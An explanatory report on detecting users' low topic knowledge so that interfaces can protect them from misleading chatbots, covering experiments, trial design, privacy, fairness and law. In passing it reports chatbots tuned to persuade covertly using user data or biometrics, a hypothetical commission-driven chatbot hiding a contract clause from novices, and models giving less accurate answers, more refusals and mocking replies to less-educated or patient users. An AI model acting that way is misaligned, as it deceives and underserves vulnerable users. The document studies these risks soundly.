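Another approach is to give users a wrong answer on purpose and see whether they accept it. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues did this in a 20-minute game in which people solved logic puzzles to choose medicines for fictional aliens (*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, 2025). Answers to two of these "probe questions" were enough to predict, with over 90% accuracy, whether a person would be in the half of participants who overrelied more on later puzzles, compared with 50% accuracy for guessing.

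Overreliance depends only partly on knowledge. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), an earlier experiment by the same group, all participants were equally expert in the invented task, yet some overrelied more than others throughout the session. Even a perfect knowledge test would have missed that difference. Personality questionnaires also barely predicted who overrelied more, although in the later experiment those people scored lower on need for cognition.

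Probe questions are hard to use in a real chatbot, because it would be wrong to lie to Ines about her pension to test whether she notices. The interface could instead give a deliberately false answer to a harmless question and correct it immediately. But Swaroop and colleagues expect overreliance to depend on the task, so Ines's response to a false claim about geography may not predict how she handles claims about annuities.

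### When an interruption is worth its cost

Whatever the detector, the interface needs a rule for acting on what it finds. Let p be the probability that a user has low topic knowledge. Let b₁ be the average benefit of the intervention to low-knowledge users, b₂ its average benefit to everyone else, and c the cost of interrupting someone. The interface should intervene when

p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₂ > c.

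The benefits and burden of an intervention need the same unit, such as correct judgements per 100 users. The burden c is then the number of correct judgements a designer would give up to spare 100 users the interruption. An experiment can measure lost time and irritation, but someone still has to decide how many correct judgements they are worth.

If b₁ is larger than b₂, the interface should intervene when p > (c − b₂)/(b₁ − b₂). If the two benefits are equal, p drops out of the rule, and even a perfect estimate of knowledge doesn't help decide whom to interrupt. If b₂ is larger, as it might be for a pause that helps people recall what they know, the interface should interrupt people estimated to be knowledgeable.

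#### How a benefit becomes negative

Either benefit can be negative, because an intervention can make people less likely to accept correct answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for people who initially disagree with an AI and then decide whether to follow it.

| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right, AI is wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |
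| Person was wrong, AI is right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |

A warning helps when it leads someone to reject a wrong answer and harms when it leads them to reject a right one. Its net benefit is w·g − (1 − w)·l, where w is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, g is the gain in correct judgements on those answers, and l is the loss in correct judgements on the right answers. Suppose the chatbot accurately tells Ines that her income stops after ten years, and a warning makes her doubt it. In that conversation, the warning harms her even without counting the interruption.

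In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing people to think raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong (g) and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right (l). Forcing therefore reduces overall accuracy when the AI is wrong less than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, people would make nearly four fewer correct judgements per 100.

People who know little also have the most to learn from accurate answers, so low knowledge could increase both g and l. Which matters more depends on how often the chatbot misleads.

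### An illustrative detector

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 users, 300 know little about annuities. The detector flags 70% of those 300 (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the other 700 unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know little | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Know more | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

If a warning works equally well on everyone, showing it only to the 350 flagged users gives 35% of the benefit of showing it to all 1,000. Showing it to 350 users chosen at random would give the same benefit. The next table shows how many correct judgements each policy adds among the 1,000 users under different assumptions about the benefit, before accounting for the downsides of interrupting them.

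| Benefit per 100 users (know little / know more) | Warn everyone | Warn the 350 flagged | Warn 350 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 50 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 12 / 2 | 50 | 28 | 17.5 |
| 20 / 0 | 60 | 42 | 21 |
| 20 / −5 | 25 | 35 | 8.75 |
| 2 / 12 | 90 | 21 | 31.5 |

Targeting does better than the lottery whenever novices benefit more from the warning. If interruptions have no downside, targeting does better than warning everyone only in the fourth row, where the warning harms people who know more. In the last row, where knowledge helps people use the warning, the detector does worse than the lottery because it picks novices, who benefit less.

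Targeting can also be the best policy when interruptions burden users. In the second row, the average benefit is 8 correct judgements per 100 flagged users and about 3.4 per 100 of the others. If the burden of interrupting 100 users is equivalent to losing fewer than 3.4 correct judgements, the interface should warn everyone. If it is equivalent to losing more than 8, the interface should warn nobody. Targeting is best only between those values. The burden of a sentence from the contract that Ines can skip is probably below that range, while that of a question she has to answer before every reply could easily be within or above it.

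The assumed detector is probably more accurate than a real one would be, because language models estimated tested knowledge poorly from conversations. A less accurate detector narrows the range in which targeting is worthwhile. If it flagged novices and others at the same rate, that range would disappear, because targeting would be a wasteful way to choose users at random.

### Trials that come close

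No published trial appears to have estimated what users know about a topic, used the estimate to trigger an intervention, and measured whether this protected them from AI persuasion. The gap extends beyond chatbots. Hartwig, Doell and Reuter, in *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions*, reviewed 172 publications and listed help for particularly vulnerable users, such as older people and adolescents, as one of six open challenges.

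#### Adapting to trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) comes closest to comparing targeted and universal interventions. Each participant answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Most groups had 30 graduates answering school science questions, and the others had 20 doctors diagnosing patients.

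One group received no intervention, another saw a "counter-explanation" (a few reasons why the AI might be wrong) with every answer, and a third saw one only when their trust was above 8. At moments of high trust, the targeted counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20% compared with no intervention. Constant counter-explanations helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people who always saw them did worse at high-trust moments than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that users examine counter-explanations less closely when they appear every time.

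This is the best evidence that fewer interventions can do more good, but it has gaps. The published significance tests compare targeted intervention with no intervention, not with constant intervention. The intervention could also change people's trust, so the high-trust moments in different groups may have come from different kinds of people. And no group saw counter-explanations at random moments as often as the targeted group saw them, so showing them less often might have helped more than choosing when to show them.

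The trigger also relied on participants reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the interaction instead, but none scored above 0.5 out of 1 on F1, the kind of score that Kostric and colleagues used for knowledge estimates. When trust was low, participants saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer, which reduced wrongful rejections by 13–31%. An interface that mistook low trust for high trust would therefore give people reasons to doubt an AI they already trusted too little.

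#### Adapting to overreliance or ability

In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues used their two probe questions to choose how to help each person. The system showed AI advice before the person's own answer, after it, or not at all, depending on the person's overreliance, the puzzle's difficulty and the AI's uncertainty. This improved accuracy among people who overrelied more and made little difference to the rest, roughly as in the third row of the benefit table. But the AI gave recommendations on logic puzzles and did not try to persuade anyone.

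*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) came closest to adapting to what a user knows. People predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the system estimated how likely each person was to be right about a particular case. It worked out a person's decision rules from a few sample predictions, let the person correct the rules, and applied them to similar cases with known answers. In an experiment with 293 people, three interfaces that used these estimates helped people trust the AI more appropriately than using the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

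The adaptation ran opposite to the one proposed for Ines. The system encouraged people to trust the AI when it was more likely to be right than they were, and to think independently when they were more likely to be right. People who knew little would therefore meet less friction. That makes sense with an honest AI whose error rate is known, but it would be dangerous with a chatbot that has a hidden aim, because the people least able to notice the aim would get the most encouragement to believe the chatbot.

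### A trial of the whole design

A trial of a targeted intervention needs four groups. One uses an ordinary chatbot, one always sees the intervention, one sees it based on an estimate of what the user knows, and one sees it at random but as often as the targeted group. Because the targeted and random groups are interrupted equally often, any difference between them comes from the knowledge estimate. Comparing the targeted group with the group that always sees the intervention shows how much protection, if any, is lost by interrupting people less often.

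Researchers would test everyone's knowledge of annuities some days beforehand, so that the test didn't put participants on their guard. They would run the estimator in all four groups. Within each group, some people would use a chatbot that is nearly always accurate and others one that often misleads. Researchers would need both versions to find out whether the best policy for one harms users of the other. Every participant would hear some accurate and some inaccurate claims, so that researchers could measure discernment.

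Measuring reliance in the usual way would spoil the comparison. The four outcomes in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* require people to answer before the AI does. Asking for that answer is itself a confirmation step, so the group meant to use an ordinary chatbot would no longer be using one. The researchers could instead compare how often each group accepts accurate and inaccurate claims.

#### Why the sample has to be large

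The trial has to detect an interaction, which here means a difference between the intervention's effect on people who know little and its effect on people who know more. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why this is hard. Suppose N people take part, half of them receive the intervention, and half of each group know little. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome. The average effect compares two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

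√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction subtracts one effect from another and so involves four groups of N/4 people. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Because the error shrinks with the square root of N, halving it takes four times as many people. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times the sample. If the interaction is half as large, the error has to shrink by half again, which makes the sample 16 times as large.

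For right-or-wrong judgements, the standard deviation σ is about 0.5. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. With one judgement per person, detecting an average effect of 10 percentage points therefore requires 784 people. Detecting an interaction of 10 points, such as an effect of 15 points on novices and 5 on others, requires 3,136, and detecting an interaction of 5 points requires 12,544. With only 784 people, the chance of detecting the 5-point interaction would be about 10%, and the estimates that reached significance would average more than three times the true size.

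These multiples apply only if the intervention helps both groups. If it helps only novices, which is when targeting makes most sense, the interaction is twice the average effect, and the trial needs no extra people to detect it.

Effects may be smaller than planners hope. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest starting with the effect expected when everything works, halving it because effects vary between people, and halving it again if half of the people ignore the intervention. A hoped-for effect of 12 points would then become 3, and detecting 3 points takes 16 times as many people as detecting 12.

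Small samples also make researchers more likely to conclude that two groups differ merely because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, a mistake the research blog Data Colada warns about. If a trial found a significant benefit for novices and a non-significant one for experts, it would still have to test the difference between the two effects to show that novices benefit more.

Comparing the targeted and random groups takes even more people, because most users have the same experience in both. In the example where the warning helps 20 in 100 novices and nobody else, targeting the warning adds 42 correct judgements per 1,000 users, and showing it at random adds 21. Detecting that difference of 2.1 percentage points would take about 17,800 people across the two groups. Since the system estimates everyone's knowledge, researchers could instead compare the group that always sees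 the warning with the group that never does, and check whether the warning's effect differs between users flagged as novices and other users. That would take about 4,000 people. But this comparison wouldn't reveal whether novices whom the detector misses take the missing warning as reassurance, so the trial would still need a targeted group whose members know that the interface warns selectively.

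## Privacy, fairness and misuse of knowledge estimates

Even if a trial showed that targeting works, an estimate of what Ines doesn't know would be as useful for misleading her as for protecting her. An interface that scores her knowledge of annuities at 2 out of 7 can show her the clause that limits the income to ten years. A chatbot whose operator earns commission on annuities could leave the clause out based on the same score, because she is unlikely to ask about it.

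An estimate that is too inaccurate for a safeguard may still be useful to a seller. In the invented example of 1,000 users, 30% of all users knew little about annuities, compared with 60% of those the detector flagged. A seller who approached only flagged users would therefore reach novices twice as often as one who approached users at random. When the detector misses a novice, the seller loses only a possible sale.

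### What a persuader gains from knowing the user

In the experiment on financial misconceptions, arguments matched to people's self-rated knowledge persuaded them more than simpler ones did. Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues tested a wider range of information about the user in *Knowledge is power?*. Their 113 participants had 297 conversations with Charlie, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that looked like a robot. Before each conversation, participants divided a fixed resource between three options in a fitness, nutrition or investment task, such as six hours between three fitness programmes. Charlie then promoted the option they had given the least, and they could change their allocation. Persuasion was measured as the increase in that option's share as a percentage of the largest increase possible, so someone who raised it from one hour to five out of six scored 80%.

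Some versions of Charlie had information about the user, including age, tendency to conform, involvement in the topic (which covered self-rated knowledge) and transcripts of earlier conversations. The researchers instructed Charlie to use this information only implicitly, to avoid seeming intrusive. Other versions had details of the programmes and products, or instructions to be extraverted and assertive. Average persuasion was 6.4% for the basic version, 11.0% with information about the user, 9.3% with details of the options and 10.3% with the assertive personality.

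In the main analysis, information about the user and details of the options both increased persuasion significantly, while personality did not. But the estimated effects of personality and user information were almost the same size (0.516 and 0.537 on a standardised scale), so the experiment doesn't show that personality matters less. None of the three significantly changed what people thought of Charlie's messages. When the researchers dropped a doubtful set of questions about the robot's gestures, the effect of user information remained significant, but the effect of option details did not (p = 0.054). They call most of the results preliminary because the sample was too small to detect modest effects reliably.

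The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from information about what people knew, since Charlie received all the user information together. Larger studies of political persuasion have found that tailoring adds little to a strong general argument. Nobody in this research tested a persuader that used an estimate of a person's knowledge to choose which facts to omit, which is the risk for Ines.

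Withholding information from a chatbot also has drawbacks. Without details of the options, Charlie sometimes invented growth forecasts for fictional companies, and a person's age helped it suggest suitable training. Still, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, suggest limiting what a potentially manipulative agent can access. An adaptive interface could give the estimate of a user's knowledge to the program that decides whether to display a contract clause, but not to the model that writes the answer.

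### Adaptation that users can't see

People can guess what a chatbot might learn from their questions more easily than what it could learn from their bodies. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participants had chosen from a list. Everyone wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In two of the conversations, the model received these measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

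Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. (The analysis left out three conversations in which people started at the neutral midpoint.)

The experiment always gave the model the signals and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects on persuasion. The signals did change what the model wrote. In a preliminary test, judges recognised adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the model had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and this more assertive style may have been what persuaded people.

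After the disclosure, the difference in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant, but the analysis found no matching drop in how far the signals shifted opinions. Because the disclosure always came at the halfway point, tiredness or practice could explain the change in ratings. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

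Heart rate reveals little about whether someone understands annuities, but Park and colleagues used typing rhythm to estimate expertise. A persuasive chatbot could receive either signal without the user seeing it.

### Who gets interrupted

A knowledge estimate can be unfair even if nobody misuses it. A detector that mistakes awkward grammar for ignorance would wrongly flag the pension manager from Lisbon, for example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 700 of 1,000 native English speakers and 700 of 1,000 second-language speakers know enough about annuities to judge an answer. The detector might wrongly flag 20% of the knowledgeable native speakers (140 people) and 40% of the knowledgeable second-language speakers (280 people).

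The designer could require stronger evidence before flagging second-language speakers as novices, until they were mistakenly interrupted only as often as native speakers. The detector would then miss more of the second-language speakers who really are novices. Reducing both errors requires a better detector. Mistaken interruptions are more unfair when the intervention is more intrusive.

### Whether people who seem less educated get worse answers

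The model itself may also treat people differently. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education. On science questions, Claude's accuracy dropped most clearly. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.61% without a biography, and it mocked the user's English in some of its refusals.

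These models are old, and few real users introduce themselves with a biography. More recent research instead varies how users write or what their messages imply about them.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 5,000 English prompts for writing tasks. Another model had translated the prompts from Chinese at different levels of fluency. Each extra point for an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale for one aspect would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points, while making a model ten times larger added about 0.21. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but their answers tended to be vague or poorly organised when the prompts were.

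Some of this gap may be unavoidable. The measure of fluency included how fully a prompt developed its ideas, and no model can use details that a user leaves out. The study also covers writing help, not factual accuracy.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested ten models on different writing styles. Of 14 invented users who consistently got poor results, nine had less than a high school education and four were elderly. The significance of these counts depends on how common those descriptions were among all the invented users.

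The research closest to topic knowledge concerns medicine. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses 22 pairs of clinical questions, with one question in each pair written as if from a patient and the other as if from a doctor. In one pair, a patient with ten days of a sedative left could not see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asked how to reduce the dose. Claude Opus warned the patient about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but none of its five answers included a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave the doctor a schedule in all five answers.

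All five models that Gringras could compare left out more of what patients needed when a patient asked than when a doctor did. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average gap was 0.38 points with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader and 0.22 with Gemini 3 Flash. The grader also affected which models looked worst. Under Gemini's grading, Claude's own gap fell to only 0.06, while Llama 4's was 0.83. Some of the difference may be reasonable caution, because the two versions of each question also differed in wording and clinical detail, and a doctor can supervise a plan that a patient would follow alone. Gringras also chose questions in which safety rules conflict with medical need, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary questions.

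The same identity can have opposite effects on a model's answers, depending on whether users state it or signal it through dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two small open-weight models refused more often when users stated that they were Black, but almost never when the request was in African American English. Answers to requests in dialect were closer to the reference text, though more negative on topics such as politics and religion. The study covered race and dialect, not education.

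For models of 2025 and 2026, the evidence supports only the claim that phrasing and apparent expertise can change the quality of an answer. No published test seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison of education levels on the leading current models. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes the sensible standard that a model may adapt its wording to the user but not the facts. An interface that told the model "this user is a novice" would add the kind of label that lowered accuracy in 2024, which is another reason to keep the estimate away from the model that writes the answers.

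### The objection that targeting is paternalistic

Many people would resent an interface that slowed them down because it had classified them as ignorant, even if it was right. Ines is an adult who asked about her own money. She didn't ask to be assessed, and the person next to her may use the same chatbot without interruption. Epistemic paternalism is philosophers' term for interfering with how someone forms beliefs, without consulting them, to improve those beliefs.

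John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a partial defence. Mill argued that a bystander may hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river. Ines wants an income for life, so showing her that this annuity stops after ten years serves her own aim. But Mill added that if the danger is uncertain, the bystander should only warn the person. An interface's estimates about the user and the answer are always uncertain, so by Mill's standard, displaying the clause is easy to justify, while blocking the purchase is not.

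Asking people to opt in answers much of the objection, since those who turn the feature on have agreed to it. But people who wrongly believe they can judge the answers see no reason to turn it on. Switching it on by default and letting people refuse would reach more of them, but failing to change a setting is weak consent. People who agree to receive help also haven't necessarily agreed to let a seller use the estimate. Wei and colleagues recommend an off mode that removes both the sensed data and the instructions for using them, while keeping the service available.

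A visible, editable estimate would let the pension manager correct a mistake that no detector could have avoided. But overconfident users could also edit it and remove their own protection, and a dishonest adviser could tell Ines to set her knowledge to "expert". Seeing the estimate also doesn't show users what the system does with it. Wei and colleagues therefore propose a constant indicator of when an agent is using sensed data, plus a log that outsiders can check. A similar log for knowledge estimates could record whether the model received the estimate and what instructions came with it.

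Processing on the user's own device suits keystrokes and heart rate best, because the chatbot doesn't need them to answer a question. The phone could compute the estimate, display the clause and send the company nothing about either. But local processing can't hide the question itself, so if Ines asks what a fixed-term annuity is, a model on the company's servers can still infer what she knows.

Separating the safeguard from the chatbot's provider addresses a different problem, the provider's conflict of interest. A company that earns money when Ines buys has little reason to interrupt her. A separate monitor, of the kind tested in *AI Watchdog*, avoids this conflict unless its operator also profits from the sale. But the monitor has to read the conversation, so if it runs on a second company's server, that company also learns about her pension. The monitor can also be wrong, and the provider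 can still estimate her knowledge for its own purposes. Running an independent monitor on her device would avoid sharing her data with a second company, but preventing the provider from misusing its own estimate requires outside audits or law.

### What European law covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover only practices that materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

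Low topic knowledge is not on the list of vulnerabilities. A lawyer could argue that it counts as a "social or economic situation", but the European Commission's guidelines exclude circumstances that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, and almost anyone may know little about a topic such as annuities. A chatbot that singled out people because they knew little would therefore probably not fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, unless their lack of knowledge was tied to a listed trait. If it deceived them and the harm was serious enough, the ban on manipulation could still apply.

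An older consumer law, the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, comes closer. It protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect. A seller who had recorded that Ines was a novice would find it harder to claim ignorance. The false claim about lifetime income could also break the directive's rules on misleading consumers, whatever she knew.

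Transparency rules under the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses a system to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data must inform the people exposed to it. This requirement would probably cover the headset experiment if a company turned it into a product. The rules don't specifically require a chatbot to disclose that it has estimated what a user knows. EU data protection law provides some protection, because people can ask to see personal data about them and have inaccurate data corrected. An estimate stored under Ines's account would normally count as personal data.

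### Reminders that a companion is not human

The chatbot notices required in New York and California don't depend on an estimate of what the user knows. Both states' laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that the user isn't communicating with a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. For users the company knows are minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break. An ordinary chatbot that answers Ines's pension questions would probably fall outside both laws.

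UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticise rules requiring chatbots to remind users that they are talking to software. They argue that reminders may worsen the distress of people who are already isolated and will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation. In an earlier study of the companion app Replika, they found that users formed friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was software.

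In an interview for WUWM's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), Laestadius said that Replika users had described great distress, including suicidal feelings, when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. She worries that a reminder could affect a vulnerable person similarly. She and another researcher also suspect that people might tell a chatbot more intimate things after being reminded that it isn't human, even though they lack the confidentiality they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

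This is a reason for caution, but it does not prove harm. An erratic companion is much more disturbing than a short notice, and an American Psychological Association expert panel recommends such notices. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Laestadius told WUWM that an emotional crisis is hard to reproduce in a laboratory and that the chatbot companies hold most of the relevant data. She wants the companies to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.
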